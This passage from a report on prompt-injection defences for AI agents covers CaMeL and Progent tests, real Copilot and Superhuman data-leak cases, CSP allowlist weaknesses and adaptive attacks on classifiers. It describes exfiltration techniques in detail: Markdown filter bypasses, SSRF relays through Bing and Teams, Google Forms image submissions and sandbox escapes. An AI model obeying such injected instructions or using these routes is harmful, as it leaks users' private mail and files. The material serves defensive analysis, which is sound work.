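Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so their figures show only the effect of planning first. Girrens and Wang measured the effect of label checks in their own design, SPA, which also plans first and uses the same two kinds of label as FIDES. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about half of all plans, typically because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted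 input. Many legitimate tasks do this, such as paying the amount stated on an invoice.

In return, most attacks fail. Ma, Li and colleagues used an automated attacker that revised its injections over six rounds. Against DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it succeeded in 16.5% of 389 cases with no restriction, 4.6% with Progent and 0.5% with CaMeL. The highest success rate on any of the five models was 7.7% with Progent and 1.8% with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, on the full AgentDojo set, 24 of 629 attacks succeeded against Progent and none did against CaMeL. However, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for Progent.

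The benefit is harder to see in these tests with the strongest models. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks on MultiAgentDojo, and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. For GPT-5.5, CaMeL therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and it lowered the model's score by 13 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these attacks were fixed and that better ones have succeeded against every leading model in public competitions. The restriction is meant to protect against those better attacks, and whether that justifies the lower score depends on what the agent could do if an attack succeeded.

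The designs also need more time and computing power. On 200 AgentDojo cases with the model Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unrestricted agent. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) reports 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 63,400 for Progent, compared with 28,000 for an unrestricted agent. Both papers promote competing designs, so there was little reason to tune CaMeL for speed.

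Restrictions interfere most with vague requests. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't plan the tasks because it isn't allowed to read the list. Ma, Li and colleagues found that Progent often responds to such requests by permitting only tools that read data, which is safe but leaves the tasks undone. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the share that GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. The small loss of usefulness on AgentDojo is therefore a poor guide to how much a general assistant would lose. A product with a narrow job, such as summarising mail, loses much less because its developer already knows which steps it needs.

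### What gets past the restrictions

A system of agents can be insecure even when each agent has its own protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran GPT-5.2 with separate CaMeL protection. A user asked the main agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent fetched the data, which contained an injection, and the main agent included the resulting summary in its request to a third agent that sent messages. The third agent's planner treated the entire request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

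The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately, much as a parameterised query does. No attack then succeeded on MultiAgentDojo, but GPT-5.5's success rate on harmless tasks fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%.

Memory creates a similar gap over time. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday tells it to pay the invoice. The plan to pay is correct, and the invoice needn't contain any instructions. The agent can stop the payment only if it has kept the label that marks the account number as untrusted.

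Untrusted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. Suppose the program books a hotel if its reviews are good. A false review can't add a step, but it can trigger the booking. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL's guarantee permits it. They also report that other researchers found a flaw in the interpreter. The flaw can leave a value marked as trusted even though untrusted text determined whether the program changed it.

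Finally, an injection can still falsify content the user asked for, such as by getting the quarantined model to leave the bank's warning out of the morning summary. Processing each message separately would prevent the stranger's message from affecting the summary of the bank's, but an attacker could still falsify the summary of their own message. CaMeL can record that a summary came from untrusted mail but cannot check whether it is true, and a policy that refused to display untrusted text would leave the employee with no summary.

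## Whether sanitisers and content policies have held in real products

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, reads an employee's private mail alongside mail from strangers, and its answers can contain images. Superhuman's email assistant works in much the same way. Both products therefore had all three features of Willison's lethal trifecta, and both relied partly on controls at the point of display to keep private data in. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed four cases in which data could get out anyway. The latest, ReLeak, consists of three attacks, each with its own row in this table:

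| Case | Control in place | Why it failed | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Link and image filter, CSP | The filter missed a valid form of Markdown, and an allowed Microsoft server fetched the attacker's address | Microsoft patched Copilot |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | CSP | The policy allowed a Google server that also stores submitted data | Superhuman switched off the affected features, then patched them |
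| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Sanitiser, CSP | The sanitiser ran after the browser had requested the image, and Bing fetched the attacker's address | Microsoft patched its servers |
| ReLeak, December 2026: images | Input classifier, CSP | Bing again passed the data on | Microsoft patched its servers |
| ReLeak: generated files | Input classifier | Microsoft's background software fetched a link in a file that Copilot had written | Microsoft patched its servers |
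| ReLeak: code sandbox | Input classifier, network isolation | Code that Copilot ran got around the isolation | Microsoft patched its servers |

The researchers all work for companies that sell AI security products, so they had a commercial reason to make the flaws sound alarming. But the vendors fixed the reported flaws, and the technical accounts are detailed enough to show which control failed and why.

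### A filter and a page that read Markdown differently

EchoLeak began with an email that any outsider could send. As Ravia (2025) explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Copilot answers questions by retrieving material from the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Ravia's group, then called Aim Labs, wrote a long email covering many office topics, so that Copilot would probably retrieve it when an employee asked about something ordinary, such as leave. The email's instructions got the model to put the most sensitive information it could see into the address of a link or an image.

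Microsoft had an input classifier to catch emails containing prompt injections, but it missed one that never mentioned an AI and read like instructions to the employee who received it.

The next control was a filter that removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. It recognised only one of Markdown's ways to write them. These two versions produce the same logo, but the second puts the address under a label:

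```
![Logo](/logo.png)

![Logo][1]

[1]: /logo.png
```

Copilot's filter removed outside addresses written in the first form but not the second, while the software that built the page processed both. The filter had the same gap for links. This is an ordinary programming error, in which two pieces of code interpret the same text differently, and it would have existed whatever model Copilot used.

### Cleaning that came too late

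A year later, the data security company Varonis found a timing error in Copilot's search feature for businesses. The attack described in *SearchLeak* (2026) starts when an employee clicks a link to Microsoft's own website. Copilot treated the search query in the link as a prompt, so an attacker could use it to tell Copilot to search the employee's mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image's address. The subject line can be all an attacker needs, because it often contains a security code.

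Microsoft had expected that answers might contain dangerous markup. Its software wrapped each answer in a code block, which makes the browser display any tags as text. But things happened in this order:

1. Copilot began streaming its answer, which included an image tag, to the page.
2. The browser found the tag and requested the image.
3. Copilot finished the answer.
4. The software wrapped the answer in a code block, and the image turned into harmless text.

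The request had already been sent by the last step, but a tester who looked only at the finished page would have concluded that the sanitiser worked.

### Allowed servers that pass data on

Copilot's page had a content security policy (CSP), so in both attacks the browser would still have blocked an image on the attacker's own server. Each research team therefore needed a server the policy allowed that would contact the attacker's server for them.

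In 2025 the policy allowed images from many sites. The `img-src` list that Ravia published has 29 different entries, and 11 of them cover every subdomain of a site. Aim Labs first found a feature of SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, that fetches whatever address it receives, but the attack worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The researchers then found a Teams server that would fetch the address without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams then requested the attacker's address with the secret at the end, which is a use of SSRF to send data out.

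SearchLeak used Bing in the same way. Bing lets people search by image, and its server fetches the image from whatever address they give. The browser's policy does not apply to the server's request.

Bing was already on the list that Ravia had published a year earlier. Anyone who had checked that list after EchoLeak for other servers that would fetch an address on request could have found this route before Varonis did. Microsoft repaired SearchLeak, but Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three further ways to get data out of Copilot without any click. Simonovich works in Ravia's group, which is now called Cato AI Labs. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, one of the attacks again put private data into an image's address and used Bing to deliver it. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, calls the channel similar to SearchLeak's, so the attack may have used a different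 feature of Bing. Cato began reporting the flaws in late July, several weeks after Varonis had publicly described its attack.

Superhuman's policy failed without a relay, because it allowed a Google server that hosts both Google Docs and Google Forms, and that server kept the data itself. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains how an image could submit a form. The owner of a form can create a link that already contains the answers, and anyone who opens the link submits them. A browser makes the same request when it tries to load the link as an image, so the answers reach the attacker's form even though no picture comes back.

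The employee only had to ask for a summary of recent mail, without opening the attacker's email. In PromptArmor's tests, a single answer from the assistant leaked the full text of several sensitive messages, and one could also leak parts of more than 40. The browser enforced the policy correctly. Superhuman's mistake was to allow a server because of one thing it does, which also permitted image requests to everything else on that server.

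In April 2026, three months after the Superhuman disclosure, PromptArmor told OpenAI that data could leak by the same route from Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI had extended to everyday tasks. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes an email that got Codex to display an image. Loading the image's address submitted the user's other emails to a Google form. OpenAI fixed the flaw.

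Allowlists can also fail when a domain on them expires. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a case from September 2025 in which the business software company Salesforce still allowed images from a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers from Noma Security registered the domain, and Salesforce's assistant sent them details of potential customers. Salesforce corrected its policy and then added a separate control on the links the assistant could write.

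The weakness also affects allowlists outside the browser page. Google's coding tool Antigravity could visit only listed sites by default, but the list included a public service that records every request it receives. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to listed servers, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor showed that an injection could supply the attacker's account key and have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic can't easily remove its own server from the list because the product needs it, so a control has to check which account a request uses as well as where it goes.

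### Leaks that don't pass through the page

Superhuman's assistant could also search the web, and its page-fetching tool accepted any address. PromptArmor got it to put private email text into an address on an attacker's server and open that address. This is a real-product example of the last of Thacker's three bugs, and the page's CSP had no effect on it. PromptArmor also found that Superhuman Go, a newer agent from the same company, didn't block images from unknown servers and displayed some from an attacker's site. The email product did have a list of allowed image servers, but the list was faulty.

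Two of the ReLeak attacks also bypassed the page, so they could work even if the answer on the screen was clean. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in the company's online storage. An email with injected instructions made it create a file containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's background software later processed the file and requested the link. Antipov reports that in the researchers' tests this happened one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

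In the remaining attack, Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly. Copilot has a code interpreter, an isolated environment in which it can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave this environment, but the researchers got around the isolation. Customers can also use the interpreter in agents they build with two other Microsoft products, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those.

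The isolation and EchoLeak's filter were both meant to be deterministic controls, but such controls can make the same mistake every time. Their advantage over a model's judgement is that engineers can usually find and fix the error.

### Weak allowlists on the wider web

Web developers had trouble with allowlists long before chat products existed. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google examined 26,011 different policies from almost 1.7 million hosts. They focused on scripts because sites used CSP mainly to limit the harm from cross-site scripting (XSS).

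"CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!" reports that 14 of the 15 domains that content security policies most often allowed as script sources hosted something an attacker could use to run code. Some servers, for example, return a script that includes part of the request, so an attacker who chooses the address can write part of the script. The browser runs it because the server is on the list. In all, 75.81% of the policies had a list of script sources that attackers could bypass. Many policies had other faults, such as allowing any script written directly into the page, and 94.68% of all policies that tried to limit scripts were ineffective.

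Weichselbaum and colleagues traced the problem to an assumption built into CSP, that an allowed domain serves only safe content. Superhuman made the same assumption about Google's server, and Microsoft made it about Teams and Bing. The researchers' figures don't apply to these cases, because images can't run code, and a server that is dangerous as a source of scripts may be harmless as a source of images. But their conclusion that nobody can maintain a safe list of allowed domains for a complex application fits what happened to Copilot's list of 29.

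For scripts, they recommended nonces, which are random values that the server creates afresh for each page and puts in both the policy and its own script tags. The browser runs only scripts with the right value, which an attacker can't guess. The idea caught on among specialists. Chromium's *Web Mitigation Metrics*, from the project behind Google's Chrome browser, describes host lists as mostly ineffective and checks for nonces or hashes, which are fingerprints of approved scripts.

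Google also used CSP widely in its own products. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, XSS accounted for 30% of Google's payments to outside bug hunters in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023. Report URI has a commercial interest in CSP because it sells CSP monitoring, and the share could have fallen partly because Google paid more for other kinds of bug. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that a well-designed policy can greatly reduce XSS.

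Nonces don't help with the image leak, however, because CSP supports them for scripts and styles but not for images. A developer who wants to restrict images still has to list the allowed servers.

In 2025, 21.9% of sites had a CSP, up from 18.5% a year earlier, according to *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's annual survey of the web. Three-quarters of the policies were no more than 86 bytes long, which leaves little room for a list of sources. The most common policies only tell the browser to use encrypted connections or restrict which sites may display the page in a frame. Among policies with rules for scripts, about 20% used nonces, and 92% contained `'unsafe-inline'`, which normally allows any script written into the page. Browsers ignore that setting in some policies with nonces, so somewhat fewer than 92% allow all such scripts.

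Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026) found `'unsafe-inline'` in 46.8% of 170,057 policies in June 2026, and nonces in 24.7%. These figures look better than the earlier survey's, probably because Report URI counted every policy, including those with no rules for scripts.

Neither survey measures how often chat products allow images from a risky server. In HTTP Archive's survey, about 0.3% of policies allowed every subdomain of google.com, including the one that hosts Google Forms. The survey doesn't separate image rules from other rules, but any chat product that allows images from all of those subdomains would have the same problem as Superhuman.

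### Rules for building the display

SearchLeak shows why software should clean an answer before the browser renders any of it. Streaming makes this harder, because a filter that checks each new piece of text separately can miss an address split across two pieces. It can also miss an EchoLeak-type image, whose label may arrive in the first paragraph and whose address may arrive in the last line. The parser can't tell that the label belongs to an image until that last line arrives.

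The frontend should therefore keep all the text received so far. Whenever more arrives, it should parse the whole answer again, filter the resulting tree and update the page from it. If this is too slow, it can show plain text while the model is writing and add the formatting after checking the complete answer.

Using the same parser for checking and display would have prevented the error in the filter that EchoLeak bypassed. If a later version of the parser accepts another way to write an image, the check receives that image too. Testers can go through the finite list of link and image forms that the parser accepts, instead of relying on a collection of known attacks, which covers only what somebody has already tried.

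The allowlist needs a different kind of review. Varonis advises companies to look for any allowed domain that fetches addresses supplied by users, and the Superhuman case adds domains that store what visitors send. A developer can ask these questions about each entry:

- Will any feature on this server request an address that a visitor supplies?
- Can the server save data from a request where an outsider can read it?
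- Can outsiders create their own sites or accounts there?
- Who owns the domain, and when does its registration expire?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, the developer should treat the server as an exit for data. The answers can change at any time, because a server's owner can add a feature without warning. Willison calls finding domains that can't leak data "a tricky proposition". It is easier to put the product's pictures on one dedicated server and allow no others. A mail summariser needs few pictures, so its developer can do this easily. Copilot's page draws on many Microsoft services, which is presumably why its list is so long.

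Software that handles the model's output outside the web page needs its own network rules. A service that scans or previews generated files shouldn't request outside addresses found in them. A code sandbox's network block should be enforced from outside the sandbox, where the code running inside can't change the settings.

These rules overlap, so one can stop an attack when another fails. In SearchLeak, either sanitising the answer in time or leaving Bing off the list of allowed image sources would have been enough. Varonis likewise describes each link in its attack chain as necessary.

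### Ordinary bugs or a recurring failure

Critics of this approach can point to how often the leaks return. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* similarly concludes from SearchLeak that prompt injection makes old web vulnerabilities dangerous again. Two months after SearchLeak, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that Varonis had found another Copilot leak, CoSnitch, which Microsoft also patched.

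Cato's researchers, who found the first and last of the four cases, think "too little progress has been made", according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. In their view, Copilot still couldn't reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks. Faisal adds that as Copilot became able to display images, write files and run code, each ability gave attackers a new way to get data out.

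Supporters of software defences can reply that each of these leaks depended on a specific flaw that engineers could repair. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report. Microsoft repaired SearchLeak and ReLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. A company that had to retrain its model could hardly respond as quickly, and it couldn't be sure afterwards that the same malicious email would no longer work.

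The attackers also reported that the controls blocked some of their attempts. Aim Labs first tried a normal link, which Copilot's filter removed. The researchers then got an image past the filter, but the CSP blocked it. Their first way around the CSP required the employee to accept an invitation. By contrast, when Rehberger attacked Bing Chat in 2023, he only had to get the model to write an image with an address on his own server. Aim Labs and Varonis still got past the later controls, but each team had to find and combine several flaws to do it.

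Bing's reappearance is the best test of the two readings. Bing was on the published list in 2025, Varonis used it in 2026, and Cato used it again after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak. This is better evidence that Microsoft's repair was narrow than that there is a limit to what repairs can do, as the critics argue. If Microsoft had removed every server that fetches outside addresses from its image list, the image attack in ReLeak would have failed even if the model followed the injected instructions. Neither Varonis nor Aim Labs described what Microsoft changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it reviewed the whole list or fixed only the reported route.

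The generated files and the code sandbox support the critics more strongly. Developers can write a rule to block a route for leaking data only after somebody has noticed it, and few people would think of a background process that opens a file minutes after the chat has ended. A model that ignored the instructions in the email would have prevented leaks through that route before anyone knew about it. Until models do that reliably, a company that gives its assistant a new ability also has to identify every server that will later handle the output.

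Four disclosed failures don't show how often these controls succeed, because researchers publish the attacks that work, not the ones that are blocked. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Microsoft knew of no theft through SearchLeak, and Cato knew of none through ReLeak. The controls may have stopped simpler attacks, or few criminals may have tried. Vendors could supply some of the missing evidence, because browsers can report every request that a CSP blocks. Some of the blocked images in assistants' answers would be harmless pictures from unlisted sites, but vendors could check a sample of the addresses to estimate how many contained private data.

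## Whether trained resistance and filters hold against attackers who adapt

Aim Labs got its EchoLeak email past Microsoft's input classifier by writing it as if it were addressed to a person. Many published tests of classifiers and trained models leave out attackers who adapt like this. They only count how many injections from a fixed list work, so a defence can score almost perfectly and still fail against someone who has studied it.

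A fixed list usually contains injections that worked on older models, and the people who build a defence often know them. A model trained on similar examples may learn to recognise them without learning to ignore injected instructions in general. AgentDojo's standard attack, for instance, puts the same kind of message into every tool result, so a model that has learned to ignore that message will pass the whole test. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 14 used automated methods to search for injections, while researchers still tested defences mainly on handwritten ones. They warn that this creates a "false sense of security".

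### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

- Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching change only the prompt. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.
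- StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model to ignore injections.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers.
- MELON and Data Sentinel rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text.

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks.

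The researchers used four kinds of attacker, each of which proposes an injection, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and revises them. The first uses calculations from inside the model, the second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, the third is a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and the fourth is a group of people.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, whereas the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The trained attacker beat StruQ in every case the researchers tried. It also bypassed Data Sentinel every time, although the Data Sentinel paper had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks.

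The researchers also compared AgentDojo's fixed attack with their search on the same models. The search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. The attack columns below give the share of scenarios in which an injection worked, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed:

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
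| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of the scenarios, though a developer who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no further protection. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based defences add no robustness holds for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini.

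CaMeL and similar designs were left out because an agent that plans before it reads untrusted text would, by design, defeat the attack in most of these scenarios.

The researchers tested human attackers in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants' combined 100% success rate therefore shows what a crowd can do rather than what a typical attacker can, though a popular product may face a crowd.

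The conditions favoured the attackers. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search received the classifiers' confidence scores. An attacker who emails a company's assistant sees none of this, but can often buy the same product and practise on it.

### Why classifiers fail too

Many of the injections that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office messages, such as a note about company policy. Stricter settings might catch more of these, but Protect AI and PIGuard were already too strict for ordinary work. With either one, the Gemini agent completed barely half as many tasks as it did without a defence.

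Attackers can also disguise an instruction so that a scanner doesn't recognise it. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how a researcher used disguised instructions on a web page to make the AI assistant Grok leak user data.

In principle, a classifier and a resistant model should stop more injections together than either would alone. If the classifier misses 10% of injections and the model follows 2% of those that reach it, only 0.2% will succeed, provided that the two failures are independent. They won't be independent if the attacker writes injections to get past both, as Willison warned in 2022. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several classifiers combined. They still consider classifiers useful, because classifiers are easy to add and stop some careless attackers.

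### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

Newer models are much harder to attack by hand, and older automated attacks often fail completely against them. But better automated attackers still succeed, so models continue to do much better on fixed tests than on adaptive ones.

The best evidence about human attackers comes from a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a centre at NIST and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

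*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models followed fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that an adaptive attacker had no successes in 50 tests each on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. However, this was a weak test, because the attacker only searched for strings of tokens to add to a prepared injection and had at most five tries for each combination of task and injection.

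*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured resistance depends on the attacker. The researchers wanted to train a small open-weight model to attack GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Such an attacker learns nothing if every attempt fails, and two existing training methods failed for this reason, scoring 0% against both models. Yin and colleagues instead trained their attacker against a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, then against Luna and finally Terra, so that it succeeded at least occasionally at the start of each stage.

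The resulting attacker broke Luna within ten attempts in 93.8% of 560 test cases, and Terra in 45.0%, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red. Without further training, the attacker also broke the newer GPT-6 Luna in 47.3% of cases. Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD with PISmith, one of the methods that had scored 0%, so a better-prepared attacker might raise SecOPD's 9.0%.

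Two reports from November 2026 let us compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the same current models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection ran AgentDojo's fixed attack 949 times against each of several open-weight models, using its own agent software. The attack never succeeded against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3, and it succeeded against GLM-5.3 only 0.1% of the time. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same three models with a team of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for injections that worked. They found "remarkably low resistance" in all three.

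They also attacked four versions of Gemini with Google's safeguards outside the model switched off. Every version became less resistant as the attacker improved, and even the most robust ones remained vulnerable to the strongest attackers, a result Google had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

In the scenarios, the injected instructions were for actions unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the injected instruction is to record someone's vital signs. This let the researchers measure whether a model follows injected instructions separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might resist a harmful request more often, but an attacker could also combine several harmless-looking steps to produce a harmful result.

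Reflection knew its fixed test had limits and commissioned Gray Swan to attack its model, Beam, with an automated tool that made up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one succeeded.

### One success in many attempts

Both of Gray Swan's results for Beam can be true because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is

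1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Other values look like this:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model is ten times as resistant, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

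Real attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark on which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. The difference was larger in Yin and colleagues' test on Terra, where attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with one attempt and 45.0% with ten. Ten independent attempts would have succeeded 87% of the time.

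The likely reason, as with Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests, is that resistance varies between scenarios. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the rest. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have broken only about 43% of the scenarios, and more attempts can never raise this above 50%. Variation between scenarios therefore makes the formula overestimate the risk to a randomly chosen product, though an attacker who can choose the weakest product benefits from that variation.

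An attacker who sees why one injection failed can improve the next, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, several models started to fail at a higher rate after contestants had made thousands of attempts, perhaps because someone had found a strategy that others could reuse. Successes against most models kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

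Attackers can also reuse an injection on a different model. The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 in the contest's benchmark worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. So an attacker can practise privately on one model and send only the best injection to the real target, whose owner never sees the failed attempts.

An attacker who sends email in bulk needs only some of the recipients' assistants to fail. Suppose 10,000 people who use the same assistant receive an injected email, and the attack has a 0.1% chance of working on each of them. The company that runs the assistant should then expect ten leaks on average, whether or not the successes are independent. If the emails contain security codes or contracts, one leak may cover the cost of the whole campaign.

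### What a lower success rate buys

A defence that can fail may still make attacks unprofitable. If a successful theft is worth $100 to the attacker and 5% of attempts work, an attempt is worth making if it costs less than $5. If only 0.05% work, it has to cost less than five cents. That would deter someone who has to research each target and write a convincing message, but an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people may well spend less than that on each one.

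Defences do make attacks take more work. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically took 13 attempts to find a working injection with no added defence and 46 with PIGuard. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid testers kept revising their attacks. Extra training for GPT-5 Mini reduced their success rate from 36.2% to 11.7%, and a monitor that checked the model's output reduced it to 7.1%, even though the testers made more attempts per task.

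Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the company notices each failed one with probability d and then blocks the attacker. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being noticed is

p / [p + (1 − p)d].

If p and d are both 1%, this is about 50%. If training cuts p to 0.1%, it falls to about 9%, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. This is much better for the defender than the earlier table suggests, but only if the company looks for failed attacks, as David C recommends. The attacker can avoid detection by practising elsewhere or spreading the attempts across many companies. Users are also unlikely to notice successful attacks. In most scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer didn't reveal it.

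The email assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts supports the case for trained models. Willison (2026) reported that it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of security rules in its prompt. So many emails arrived that Google suspended the assistant's account, which shows how easy a crude campaign can be to notice.

If the attempts had been independent, 6,000 failed attempts would make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely, at 95% confidence. But this applies only to attackers like those who took part. Irarrázaval (2026), who ran the test, writes in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that he considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. He also thinks a weaker model might have failed the test.

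### How low the rate has to be

Experts have mostly set limits by the kind of harm, without giving a number for each use. Willison comes closest, with 95% for some unnamed applications. Otherwise, he and David C mainly describe where the possible harm rules out a language model. Nasr and colleagues propose no acceptable rate, and point out that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it is secure.

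A company can work out its own limit by dividing the yearly loss it will accept by the number of injections it expects and the cost of each success. Suppose it expects 1,000 injections a year and will accept an average loss of $1,000. The costs below are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| Use | Cost of one success | Highest acceptable rate per attempt | Failed attempts needed to support it |
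| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries that the user can easily check | $10 | 10% | About 30 |
| Access to routine internal email | $1,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Access to customer records, with a way to send them out | $100,000 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |
| Large payments without approval | $1 million | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

The last column gives the number of independent attempts that would all have to fail before the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. This number is about three divided by the limit. The test attackers would also have to be as capable as real ones, and the company would need to repeat the test when the model changed.

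By this measure, today's evidence may be enough for a summariser with no private data to leak. It may also be enough for using the best models with routine email, though 6,000 attempts by volunteers are weak evidence of how a determined attacker would do. It is far from enough for large payments. Customers may find even a good published figure hard to use. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only Anthropic's showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI has since published a figure for 15 attempts on GPT-6 Astra, but its 8.5% is thousands of times too high for the last two rows. For those uses, the company needs code that blocks the transfer or payment, or a person who checks each one.

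## Who is held responsible when an injection succeeds

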